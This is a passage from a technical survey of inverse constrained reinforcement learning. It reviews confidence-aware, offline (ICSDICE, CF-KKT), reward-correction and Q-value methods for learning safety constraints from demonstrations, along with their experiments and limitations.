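*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the spread of the Beta distribution directly. The user sets a confidence level, and the learner looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. At 80 per cent, it replaces φ with the value that φ exceeds with probability 0.8. This value is 0.2 for Beta(1,1) and 0.43 for Beta(20,20), so the costs are 0.8 and 0.57. Greater uncertainty now raises the cost, which it didn't do when the cost depended only on the mean.

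The distribution now describes a whole trajectory. A network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs two fractions, one in favour of "allowed" and one in favour of "forbidden". Their totals over all demonstrations are added to a and b respectively. If every demonstration contributes 0.9 to "allowed" and 0.1 to "forbidden", ten demonstrations give Beta(10,2), and φ is 0.75 at 80 per cent confidence. A hundred give Beta(91,11) and a φ of 0.87. More demonstrations therefore allow a looser constraint at the same confidence.

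This also provides a way to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. The user sets a target reward and, if the policy falls short, adds demonstrations and trains again. The rule assumes that the policy falls short because it has too little data. If no policy can reach the target under the true constraint, the user could keep collecting forever.

The experiments used the benchmark's tasks and 50 repetitions, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the robots. At 70 per cent confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30 per cent on every robot except the pendulum. At 80 per cent confidence, the walker's violation rate fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent lowered both violations and reward. The differences from variational ICRL after training were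 statistically significant for reward on all seven tasks and for violation rate on all but the pendulum (p = 0.084).

The researchers treat a violation rate below 30 per cent as confirmation of 70 per cent confidence, but these are different quantities. The violation rate under any one learned constraint should be near zero if the constraint is strict enough, and may reach 100 per cent if it is too loose. The two are related only on average over many learned constraints, and only if the policies obey those constraints.

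They also measured calibration, using 250 trajectories that satisfied the true constraint and 250 that broke it. If a well-calibrated network gives each trajectory in a group an 80 per cent chance of being feasible, about 80 per cent of the group will be feasible. The new method was better calibrated than variational ICRL on four robots and about the same on the pendulum. This is useful evidence about the network's predictions, but it doesn't test whether the true φ lies above the chosen quantile as often as claimed.

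*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its policies can still violate the true constraint. The method is also slow, because it compares every trajectory of the policy with every demonstration. Since the votes come from a learned similarity measure, a hundred copies of the same route could make the network very confident about places the route provides no evidence about, such as row C in the grid.

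Guiliang Liu and Pascal Poupart co-wrote the benchmark and confidence-aware papers, and Liu also co-wrote the uncertainty-aware paper. Overlapping teams therefore produced the comparisons in which each new method beats variational ICRL, and they tuned both the new method and the baselines.

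## Learning the cost offline, without running the policy

An online ICRL learner has to violate the constraint it is trying to learn, because it can raise the cost of the lower bridge only after its own policy has crossed it. This is harmless in a simulator, but without one, each new policy has to run on a real robot or car, and the early policies are the most likely to violate the constraint. A cost budget doesn't prevent this, because the learner doesn't yet know what to count against it.

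Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, argue that running the policy to collect samples is infeasible where data collection is dangerous and expensive. Their method, ICSDICE, instead learns from a fixed dataset of transitions from the expert and from other policies that may have violated the constraint. Each transition includes its reward but no label for whether it violates the constraint.

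### Estimating behaviour from recordings

Without a simulator, the learner can't run a new policy to see how often it visits each state-action pair. It has to estimate this by reweighting the recorded transitions. Methods that do so are called distribution correction estimation (DICE). *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) applies the idea to problems where the cost is known.

They search over occupancy measures instead of policies. Not every table of frequencies belongs to a policy, so ρ has to satisfy a flow equation in every state s:

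Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′,a′)P(s|s′,a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′,a′). In words, a policy is in a state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Subject to this, the learner maximises

Σ ρ(s,a)r(s,a) − α D(ρ‖ρ_D),

where ρ_D is the distribution of pairs in the dataset. The divergence D is the average over the dataset of f(w), where w(s,a) = ρ(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a) is the weight of a pair and f is a convex function that is zero at w = 1. The penalty therefore grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from the recorded behaviour. It is there because the learner can't check its estimates, and without a penalty it would favour pairs whose value it had overestimated.

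Lee and colleagues show that the best weights have an explicit formula. If f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, it is

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 + e(s,a)/α),

where e(s,a) measures how much better the action is than the average value of the state, after subtracting any penalty for its cost. Better actions get weights above 1, and much worse ones drop out.

Suppose a dataset contains three routes in equal numbers. One returns 10, the expert's returns 8, and on the third the driver gets lost and earns nothing. Without any constraint, the penalised problem has the following solutions:

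| α | Share of route worth 10 | Share of route worth 8 | Share of route worth 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 9.3 |
| 6 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 9.1 |
| 10 | 47% | 40% | 13% | 7.9 |

Even with a known cost, reweighting can produce unsafe policies. Lee and colleagues point out that errors in estimated rewards may do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones. Costs need more accurate estimates because the learner compares their estimated total with a fixed limit. When Lee and colleagues constrained the plain estimate, the deployed policy could exceed the limit. They therefore constrain a pessimistic estimate, which is the highest cost they can get by reweighting the data without moving too far from the original dataset. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another way to estimate costs accurately.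 An offline ICRL learner faces the same estimation error and must also learn the cost function.

### Superior distributions

ICSDICE mainly deals with hard constraints. To find the cost, Quan and colleagues look for superior distributions, which are the occupancy measures of policies that earn more reward than the expert.

If the expert is optimal under a hard constraint, every superior distribution must contain a violation. Otherwise, its policy would satisfy the constraint and earn more reward than the expert's, so the expert wouldn't be optimal. Chou, Berenson and Ozay used the same reasoning for single trajectories in 2018.

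Suppose the recorded route worth 10 consists of steps A, B, C and D, and the expert's route worth 8 consists of A, E, F and D. At least one step of the better route is forbidden. The expert took both A and D, so the forbidden step must be B, C or both, but the data don't show which.

Liu and colleagues require every superior distribution to have a positive cost on at least one pair that it visits and the expert's demonstrations don't. In the example, a cost on B, on C or on both would satisfy this rule. If the dataset also contains a route A, B, G, D worth 9, a cost on C alone is no longer enough, but a cost on B alone still is. Quan and colleagues encourage sparse costs, hoping that the constraint will transfer to new tasks, and this favours a cost on B alone. But forbidding C and G while allowing B fits the recordings equally well, so the choice between them rests on the preference for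 sparse costs.

A learner cannot list every superior distribution, because any mixture of the route worth 10 and the expert's route is also superior. It can instead find a high-reward distribution that the current cost allows, assign it a cost, and repeat. Once B is forbidden, the expert's route is the best one left, and the search can stop.

A superior distribution can combine parts of different recorded runs. If one driver was quick in the first half of the trip, another was quick in the second, and both passed the same junction, the flow equation lets the learner join the two quick halves. The learner can then discover a violation even though both drivers earned less reward than the expert.

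Working with averages also avoids the maximum-entropy model's mistake in the frozen-lake example, where the learner inferred a ban on the ice because a lucky crossing beats the certain route. A policy that crosses the ice gets less reward on average than the expert, so the learner has no reason to infer a ban. This works only if the dataset contains enough crossings to estimate the average. If it contained a single crossing, on which the ice held, the learner would make the same mistake.

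In a plain list of transitions, the hundredth step of a run counts as much as the first, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the hundredth should count only 37 per cent as much. Quan and colleagues therefore discount both the learned and the recorded distributions, which removes this bias from the comparison between them.

### Where the rule fails

The divergence penalty can keep the learner from detecting a violation. In the table above, the solution for α = 10 earns 7.9, slightly less than the expert's 8. From this solution alone, the learner would conclude that no constraint is needed to explain the expert's behavior, although a third of the recordings take the forbidden route. With α = 6, it would detect the violation.

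More basically, the learner can't put weight on behaviour that nobody recorded. If no run in the dataset crosses the lower bridge, no distribution within the data earns more reward than the expert, and the bridge gets no cost. ICSDICE can therefore learn a rule only if someone in the data has broken it. Traffic recordings may well contain enough careless drivers, but a hospital or chemical plant would not create such data on purpose. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* describes a similar limit on DICE methods for imitation, which either assume that the data cover all the relevant behaviour or add a penalty that reduces performance.

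Mistakes by the expert also lead to wrong costs. If one demonstration includes step B by accident, the rule can no longer assign a cost to B and must assign it to C instead. If the expert overlooked an allowed route worth 8.5, that route counts as superior, and the rule forbids one of its harmless steps.

The rule doesn't carry over to soft constraints either. Suppose an expert enters a cell in 20 per cent of episodes, and a policy that outperforms the expert enters it in 30 per cent. Every step the policy takes also appears in the demonstrations, so there are no steps left to assign a cost to.

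Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints accurately, outperformed the other methods they tested, and worked in high-dimensional environments. Zhang and colleagues, who later used ICSDICE as their main baseline, found its constraints much less accurate.

### Inventing the violations in a model

Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in an October 2026 preprint, learns the constraint without recordings of unsafe behaviour. It trains a neural network on the expert's transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then uses this model to generate unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

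The procedure for generating it is as follows:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the expert's actions.
3. Run each version through the learned model from the same starting state, and run the expert's own actions through it too.
4. Add up the rewards in each run, plus an estimate of what the expert would go on to earn from the final state.
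5. Keep the altered versions that score higher than the expert's actions.

The estimate in step 4 matters because an altered run can gain reward for 24 steps and still end in a bad state. For example, a robot that throws itself forward moves fast until it falls. Running the expert's actions through the model as well gives both runs the same starting state and the same imperfect model.

The kept runs serve as examples of forbidden behaviour. The constraint network scores each state-action pair, where a positive score means "forbidden" and zero or below means "allowed". Training pushes the average score of each kept run above a positive margin.

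A lemma justifies this selection. Suppose the expert's remaining return from some state is 8, and no allowed plan can do better. An alternative sequence of actions earns 6 over the next 24 steps and ends in a state from which the best allowed continuation earns 4. If all 24 steps were allowed, the sequence and its continuation would form an allowed plan worth 10, which contradicts the assumption. At least one of the 24 steps must therefore be forbidden. If no allowed continuation exists, its value is minus infinity, so the sequence can't beat the expert's return.

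This is the argument for superior distributions applied to short stretches of behaviour, and it also doesn't identify the forbidden step. Zhang and colleagues instead raise the average score of the whole run, reasoning that violations usually last for many steps. On the half-cheetah, whose constraint is a position limit, none of the kept runs violated the constraint at the first step and 83 per cent did at the last. Training therefore also raises the scores of some early steps that don't violate the constraint.

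### The globally optimal expert

The lemma requires the expert's trajectory to be the best of all allowed trajectories, not just better than small variations on it. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left for a reward of 8, although passing on the right is allowed and would earn 9. The expert's trajectory can still be locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it. But an altered trajectory that passes on the right would correctly score higher, so the learner would wrongly mark the right side as forbidden.

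The lemma also assumes a perfect model of the environment and a perfect estimate of the best allowed continuation. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly and treat the lemma as a guide. In their maze tests, the expert is probably good but not optimal, because it follows the shortest path on a grid with a simple controller, while the reward depends on the distance to the goal at each moment and on the effort spent.

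The model is also used further from its training data than "near the demonstrations" implies. On the robots, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the expert action is 0, about 62 per cent of the altered actions end up at −1 or 1. The model, trained only on expert behaviour, then has to predict the effect of 24 steps of these often extreme actions. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the model among their method's limitations.

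On the five robot tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the kept runs violated the true constraint at least once, and between 75 and 100 per cent of the individual states were violations. The learner never saw this constraint. These figures apply to states that the model predicted, which a real robot might not have reached. The comparison group was also the suboptimal dataset, where violations were less common, rather than the altered runs that the selection had rejected. If violent actions nearly always break the constraint, the rejected runs may contain almost as many violations, and the reward test would then explain less of the high violation rate.

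### Placing the boundary

A network trained only on the invented violations could classify everything as forbidden and still fit its training data. CF-KKT therefore adds terms for the expert's transitions, based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal solution of a smooth constrained problem normally satisfies. If no limit restricts the expert, a small change in action should not increase the reward. When the expert is at a limit, a small change could increase the reward, but only by crossing the limit. If the expert consistently passes up a change that would increase the reward, that is therefore evidence of a limit, and the direction of the change shows which side is forbidden.

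Other terms penalise positive scores on the expert's transitions and keep those scores from becoming very negative, so that the boundary stays close to the demonstrations.

The exact KKT conditions link each step to the next, because an action affects everything that follows. Training on them gave infinite or undefined losses on two robots and ruined the reward on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply simplified conditions to one transition at a time. These ignore an action's later effects, so a runner that slows down now to keep its balance later can look as if a constraint limits its speed.

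They also trained the network with each of the two ingredients alone. Trained only on invented violations, it rejected every transition in the suboptimal dataset on all five robot tasks. It still ranked states well, scoring a random forbidden state above a random allowed one 78 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. With the KKT terms alone, it ranked 56 per cent of pairs correctly and allowed too many transitions on four of the five tasks. The full method ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly. The share of transitions it allowed was off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the invented violations alone and 23 for the KKT terms alone.

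Accuracy varied widely between robots around these averages. The full method ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly on the half-cheetah, but only 60 per cent on a hopping robot with a limit on its foot angle and 62 per cent on an ant with a limit on its joint speeds, which is not far above guessing. The KKT terms alone ranked 98 per cent correctly on the half-cheetah. Zhang and colleagues chose that robot to compare the KKT terms with online methods. The KKT terms led to fewer violations than the classifier or maximum likelihood, and about as many as the GAIL-style method. The result might have been quite different on another robot.

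### Comparison in mazes

The maze tests used four two-dimensional layouts with different forbidden regions. Each learner had about 30,000 expert transitions, and the baselines also had 7,000 suboptimal ones that could contain violations. The baselines included ICSDICE and SMODICE, an offline imitation method that matches the expert's distribution of states. Zhang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves and had to modify SMODICE, which isn't designed to produce a constraint.

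Accuracy here is the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden regions, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The average overlap was 0.707 for CF-KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. For every method, the 15 per cent of positions with the highest scores counted as forbidden. This makes methods with different score scales comparable, but it tests how well each method ranks positions, not where it would draw the boundary.

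They then planned routes with each learned map and with the true one. The table gives the share of time steps spent in the forbidden region, and the return.

| Maze | Violations: true map | Violations: ICSDICE | Violations: CF-KKT | Return: true map | Return: ICSDICE | Return: CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% | −58.2 | −45.8 | −55.6 |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% | −70.2 | −63.4 | −68.5 |
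| Disk | 0.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | −48.5 | −47.1 | −48.3 |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% | −68.3 | −56.4 | −62.4 |

Even the true map leads to some violations, because the controller cuts corners. ICSDICE has a higher return than CF-KKT in every maze, but its return also exceeds the true map's, which suggests that it gets the extra reward by driving through forbidden areas. CF-KKT is closer to the true map in both return and violations.

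### Comparison on robots

Zhang and colleagues ran the robot tests on five tasks and datasets from the ICSDICE paper, in MuJoCo, the simulator that the variational benchmark also uses. CF-KKT learned the constraint from 50,000 expert transitions. The baselines used the same expert transitions plus 200,000 suboptimal ones. The table shows how many steps violated the constraint in a 1,000-step episode, averaged over 10 seeds.

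| Robot and limit | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Change from ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 | −96.8% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 | −81.4% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 | −84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 | −34.6% |
| Walker, forward speed | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 | −56.3% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks. It also earned more reward on the ant with limited joint speeds (2,449 against 2,265) and on the hopper (454 against 420). On the other three tasks it earned less, for example 1,130 against 1,257 on the ant with a speed limit. SMODICE violated the walker's constraint half as often as CF-KKT, but its return was much lower.

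The half-cheetah result is the weakest. The standard deviations there were 59 for ICSDICE and 49 for CF-KKT, so with ten seeds the difference could easily be chance. The difference also depends on the settings. CF-KKT had 80.2 violating steps when the altered runs were 48 steps long instead of 24, and 84.6 when it kept the best quarter of the altered runs instead of every one that beat the expert. Both are about the same as ICSDICE's 83.0. The default of 24 steps gave the fewest violations on all five tasks, so if Zhang and colleagues chose it by looking at these results, the comparison somewhat favors their method.

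The difference in data is also smaller than it looks. CF-KKT doesn't use the 200,000 suboptimal transitions to learn the constraint, but it still trains the final policy on those that the learned constraint classifies as safe. Zhang and colleagues kept this step so that all the methods would train their policies in the same way. In the robot tests, the complete procedure therefore still relied on recordings that may contain violations.

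This filtering may also explain why CF-KKT reduced violations so much on the hopper, even though its ranking there was only a little better than guessing. It let through 24 per cent of the suboptimal transitions, although 45 per cent were in fact allowed. Any strict filter makes the policy rely more on the expert's data, which are safe. Training the same policy on the expert's 50,000 transitions alone would be the natural control, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

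### When the form of the constraint is known

The learned model also helps when the learner knows the constraint's form and is missing only a numerical value in it. In this case, Zhang and colleagues skip generating violations and solve the KKT conditions for the whole trajectory with a mixed-integer programming solver. From a single demonstration, they estimated the half-cheetah's position limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. ICSDICE, restricted to the same kind of constraint, estimated it as −1.23, even with additional suboptimal data.

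On an ant with the same limit, the two methods' estimates were about equally far off, at −2.05 and −3.99. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to the demonstrations, which satisfied the optimality conditions less well. So even an estimate of a single number can be off by a third if the expert isn't close to optimal.

### Errors in the reward

CF-KKT uses the reward both to select altered runs and to compute the KKT terms, which depend on the reward's gradient, or how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. A network can predict rewards accurately and still get this gradient wrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict its values, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps.

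Also training the network to match the gradient brought the half-cheetah back to 51.1. But this requires the true gradient, which nobody has if the reward is really unknown. It also didn't fully fix the problem elsewhere. The ant with limited joint speeds had 67.0 violating steps with the improved reward network, compared with 15.3 with the true reward.

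## Replacing the cost network by a correction to the reward

Most of the methods so far solve three problems nested inside one another. The innermost trains a policy, the next adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ until the policy meets its budget, and the outermost changes the cost function. If we hold λ fixed, the penalised objective from the forward step is

J(π) − λ(Jᶜ(π) − ε) = (expected total of r − λc under π) + λε.

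The term λε is the same for every policy, so optimizing the policy is an ordinary decision problem with the reward r − λc. A learner could therefore keep the known r and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a single reward correction Δ = −λc, without separating λ from c.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) proposed replacing the cost network with a correction to the reward in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue, there and in a blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, that fixing the reward was supposed to make the problem easier than IRL, but the standard approach may make it harder again by solving a constrained problem in the inner loop.

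### When the multiplier is redundant

Hugessen and colleagues start from the game of Kim and colleagues, in which the expert's own expected cost serves as the budget:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E) − J(π) + λ(Jᶜ(π) − Jᶜ(π_E)).

Here λ and c appear only as a product. If the class of cost functions contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, the learner can fix λ = 1 and learn the scale as part of c. Fixing λ = 1 can't raise the optimal value, because λ could already equal 1, and can't lower it, because for any λ and c the function λc is also in the class.

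The condition rules out the usual network output between 0 and 1. In the two-path problem, the short path returns −4 and the expert's long path −6, so a penalty has to exceed 2 to make the long path better. If the paths differ in a single step, a cost of at most 1 lowers the short path's return only to −5. A separate multiplier would scale the cost up enough, but without one the output has to be unbounded. Unbounded costs violate one of the assumptions behind Kim and colleagues' regret bounds, though Hugessen and colleagues reasonably reply that neural versions of the game don't satisfy those assumptions anyway.

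A second, stronger part of their theorem is that ICRL is a case of IRL if the reward and the costs are all weighted sums of the same features, with weights of either sign. This is less useful than it sounds, because a cost function that can take any form the reward can take can also cancel the reward completely, and then the policy can only match the expert's average features. The known reward no longer matters, as in Kim and colleagues' game when the class of costs is too rich. The practical method keeps its costs from going far below zero, so the reward still matters there.

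### What a single correction leaves out

The correction combines the cost and its multiplier λ, so the learner no longer recovers them separately. A correction of −6 could be a cost of 1 with λ = 6 or a cost of 6 with λ = 1. This makes no difference in the training task, but a new task may need a different multiplier.

Replacing the cost network with a correction to the reward also removes the budget, so the objection by Lindner and colleagues applies. In the one-step problem with a risky and a safe action, no correction makes the policy that takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time uniquely optimal.

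An entropy term makes the optimal policy unique. With an entropy weight of 1, a correction of −1.85 makes the agent take the risky action 30 per cent of the time. But if the reward for the risky action rises from 1 to 2, the agent takes it 54 per cent of the time with the same correction, while a budget of 0.3 would still limit it to 30 per cent.

### Making it work in practice

In the basic version, Hugessen and colleagues clip the network's cost output to between 0 and 20 and rescale the rewards as training proceeds. Clipping has a drawback, because an output that has hit the limit gives the network no gradient to learn from. They therefore tested three changes:

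- **A penalty instead of clipping.** The output is free to grow, apart from an activation function that shrinks negative values, and the loss includes 0.1 times the average squared cost of the expert's steps. Unlike the sparsity penalty of Anwar and colleagues, this one applies only to the expert's data, so nothing holds the cost down elsewhere.
- **Separate critics.** A critic is a network that estimates future reward. One critic estimates the known reward and another the learned cost, and the policy maximises the difference. The first critic then has a fixed target, while only the second has to follow a cost that keeps changing. The policy trains for 500,000 steps before the cost critic comes in.
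- **Resets.** Networks that have trained for a long time on one target adapt poorly to a new one. The learner sees the true reward from the start and the cost only gradually, so it could get stuck near the nominal policy. Reinitialising a network's last layer from time to time counters this. When the critics are separate, only the cost critic is reset, since the reward it complements never changes.

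The training loop now has two levels because the forward step no longer has to adjust λ. The constraint step still compares the policy with the expert.

### Results on the benchmark's robots

Hugessen and colleagues ran the method on the five robots from the variational ICRL benchmark, with five seeds and 5 million steps each. They compared it with the benchmark's implementations of maximum likelihood and of the GAIL-style method, which already used a reward plus a learned correction. They left out variational ICRL. For their main results, they divided each reward by the expert's, combined the results across all five robots, and reported four summary statistics, including the mean and the median.

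The basic version violated the constraint less often than maximum likelihood, with a statistically significant difference on three of the four statistics. Its reward was also generally higher, though not always significantly. With all three changes, it earned significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. It also beat the GAIL-style method on nearly every statistic except the median.

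The results on individual robots are less clear. In three of the five tasks, at least one variant achieved clearly higher reward than maximum likelihood without clearly more violations. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped for both reward and violations. Hugessen and colleagues say the method's main weakness is its large variation between seeds.

Most of the gain from the three changes came from replacing clipping with the penalty, especially on the walker. Separate critics alone slightly reduced the reward, and resets alone slightly raised the violation rate, although these effects were mostly not significant. Using separate critics and resets together helped a little.

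The benchmark had found that the GAIL-style method performed badly with imperfect demonstrations, so Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on the half-cheetah, with violations in 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the expert's trajectories. The GAIL-style method collected no reward before its first violation. The full version of the new method and maximum likelihood both had violation rates near zero. The new method collected more reward on average than maximum likelihood in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. So the weakness found in the benchmark was specific to the GAIL-style method, and learning a correction to the reward doesn't in itself require clean data.

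The comparison has a serious confound, because the new method trains its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, while the baselines use PPO. Hugessen and colleagues tried the Lagrangian method with SAC, using six combinations of learning rates, but none worked well across the five robots. The multiplier may make training fragile, or six combinations may have been too few. They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL but do not claim that it is always better. Ease of tuning may be the stronger argument for IRL, since they adjusted only the learning rate of the cost network, choosing between two values for each robot, whereas the earlier methods needed many task-specific settings.

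### How many samples each approach needs

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They call learning a correction "inverse reward correction". Many corrections explain the same expert, and so do many cost functions, so they ask how much data a learner needs to estimate the whole set of valid answers to within an error ε_s. With S states, A actions and rewards of at most R, the numbers of samples that suffice are, up to logarithmic factors,

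- 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε_s²) for a reward correction, and
- γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε_s²) for a cost function.

Ignoring σ and the other constants, the second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

Intuitively, the extra factor arises because a learner that explains the expert with a cost must first find out which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since those are the ones that need a higher cost. It must estimate these differences in reward from data, and σ grows when some of them are close to zero. With a correction, the learner only has to make the expert's actions at least as good as the others.

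The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions and a learner that can query any state-action pair. Each query returns a random next state and an action that the expert would take in that state. The learner can therefore get expert actions even for states that the expert would never enter, which recorded demonstrations can't provide. For soft constraints, the cost bound also assumes a deterministic expert.

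These are upper bounds, so they show how many samples are enough, but not whether ICRL needs more. They also measure error differently, one as a distance between rewards and the other as a distance between costs. Still, the result is consistent with the robot experiments, in which the simpler problem was easier to solve.

### When the correction stops working

The simpler method has a drawback when the learner reuses the correction. Liu and colleagues had shown with their penalty of 1.1 that a small change in reward can make a forbidden path attractive again. Yue and colleagues work out an example in a grid of two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column and earns 10 for reaching the top. A forbidden cell lies halfway up, so the expert goes round through the right column. With a discount factor of 0.7, a correction of −3 on the forbidden cell explains the detour.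 From the cell below it, going straight up is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9, which is less than the 2.4 for going round.

In the new environment, the reward at the top is 20 and the agent sometimes slips on four of the cells. Going straight up is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and going round is worth only 4.0, so the agent crosses the forbidden cell. A hard constraint would have ruled out crossing that cell, whatever the reward.

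Whether the correction fails depends on its size. Any penalty above 2.5 explains the expert's behavior in the original grid. With the reward doubled, and ignoring the slips, the penalty must exceed 5. A learner that chose −6 would have been safe in both environments, but the demonstrations don't favor −6 over −3. Gradient training also tends to stop at a small penalty, because the cost of a cell nearly stops growing once the policy avoids it.

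Yue and colleagues state the general condition in terms of Q-values, the expected total reward after taking an action. The correction fails if the move to the new environment raises the Q-value of a forbidden action above that of the expert's action. This happens when the forbidden action's Q-value increases more than the expert's, by an amount greater than the expert's original lead. In the grid, that lead was 0.5. The value of going up rose by 4.9 and that of going round by 1.6, a difference of 3.3.

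### Conditions for safe transfer

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost keeps the agent away from every state-action pair that was forbidden and tempting in both environments, where tempting means that the pair would have earned more than the expert's choice. The proof is almost immediate, since a positive cost with a budget of zero is a ban, but it assumes that the learner has estimated the cost accurately. The result does not cover pairs that become tempting only in the new environment, like the cells in row C of the multi-task grid, which no expert had a reason to enter.

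With a soft constraint, even a cost function can fail in a new environment. Suppose the true cost of a cell is 1, the budget is 0.8 (leaving discounting aside), and the learned cost is 0.85, which is high enough to explain why the expert never goes straight through the cell. If the agent in a new environment reaches the cell on only 90 per cent of its attempts, the expected learned cost of an attempt is 0.765, which is within the budget, although the expected true cost is 0.9. The learned cost is guaranteed to hold if the dynamics stay the same and the expert's old behaviour is still optimal under the true constraint, but a really new task is unlikely to meet both conditions.

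The cost function still has an advantage here, because a change in reward doesn't affect whether a policy is within budget. In one grid with a soft constraint, Yue and colleagues raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The learned cost kept the agent safe at every step, while the correction kept it safe only up to 1.4.

Safety alone is easy to achieve by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, so Yue and colleagues also bound how much reward is lost by using a transferred cost. The loss is small if the old and new dynamics are similar and the learned cost already works well with the new reward. The bound requires the same true constraint in both environments and policies that visit every allowed state with some minimum frequency. It also has a constant that grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so for long tasks it shows which quantities affect the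 loss but gives little indication of how large the loss will be.

### The transfer experiments

The main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids with hard constraints and three seeds. In the original versions, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and 5 per cent of moves were random. The new versions raised the goal rewards to 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids, and the share of random moves to 10 per cent. The correction converged in fewer iterations than ICRL in the original grids. In the new ones, it led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the costs learned by ICRL reduced violations to zero and raised the reward to the expert's level.

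This test is harsh for a correction, and in one sense artificial. The goal is the only source of reward, so raising its value from 1 to 7 only changes the units, and multiplying the correction by 7 as well would have left the agent's preferences unchanged. But a learner that has stored only the correction Δ has no rule for rescaling it when the new task has several rewards that change by different amounts.

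The other test used the half-cheetah with its usual limit of −3. Yue and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. The correction again reached zero violations sooner in the original environment but failed to keep the robot safe in the new one, where the learned cost generalised better. Because the reward changed so little, the noise may have caused most of this failure. The test also used three seeds and the basic version of the correction, without the penalty that had improved it most.

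### Whether the two papers disagree

The two papers are mostly about different questions. In 2024, Hugessen and colleagues measured how well the policy behaves in the environment where it was trained, and Yue and colleagues agree that the correction is easier to learn there. The failures occur after the environment changes, which Hugessen and colleagues didn't test.

Hugessen and colleagues write that their method involves no loss of transferability, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, but the two papers describe different procedures. Hugessen and colleagues would turn the learned penalty back into a cost, put it into a constrained problem for the new task, and find a new multiplier there. Yue and colleagues add the old correction to the new reward at its original size. In their two-column grid, the first procedure would have worked, because the correction is −3 on the forbidden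 cell and zero everywhere else. Treating it as a cost of 3 with a budget of zero bans only that cell.

Not every reward correction can be converted into a constraint later. In the two-path problem, a bonus of 3 on the expert's path explains the demonstrations just as well as a penalty of 3 on the short one, but a bonus can't be turned into a ban. Yue and colleagues' definition allows bonuses. The 2024 method discourages them, and its penalty on the expert's steps pushes the cost of allowed behaviour towards zero, as the conversion requires. Small errors would remain, though, and with a budget of zero, even a cost of 0.01 on a harmless step forbids it. A positive budget would tolerate such errors, but someone would have to choose it in the arbitrary units of the learned penalty.

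Neither paper tested the conversion, so the claim that it loses nothing is unproven, though plausible for hard constraints. If the agent will stay in the environment where it learned, the reward correction seems the better choice because it is simpler to train. For reuse in another environment, the learner needs a cost with a budget, even if it obtained that cost by IRL.

### Putting safety into the Q-values

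Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, go further and learn no constraint at all. They object that the method of Anwar and colleagues multiplies φ over a trajectory, so a single doubtful step counts against every later one and the agent has no incentive to return to safety. Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates each step through its Q-value.

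A classifier estimates the probability d(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. Where d is close to 1, the Q-value is computed from the ordinary reward. Where d is low, the Q-value is computed mainly from a penalty of log d, which is −0.7 at d = 0.5 and −4.6 at d = 0.01. An action that leads back to states like those in the demonstrations still gets a good Q-value, because the penalties end there.

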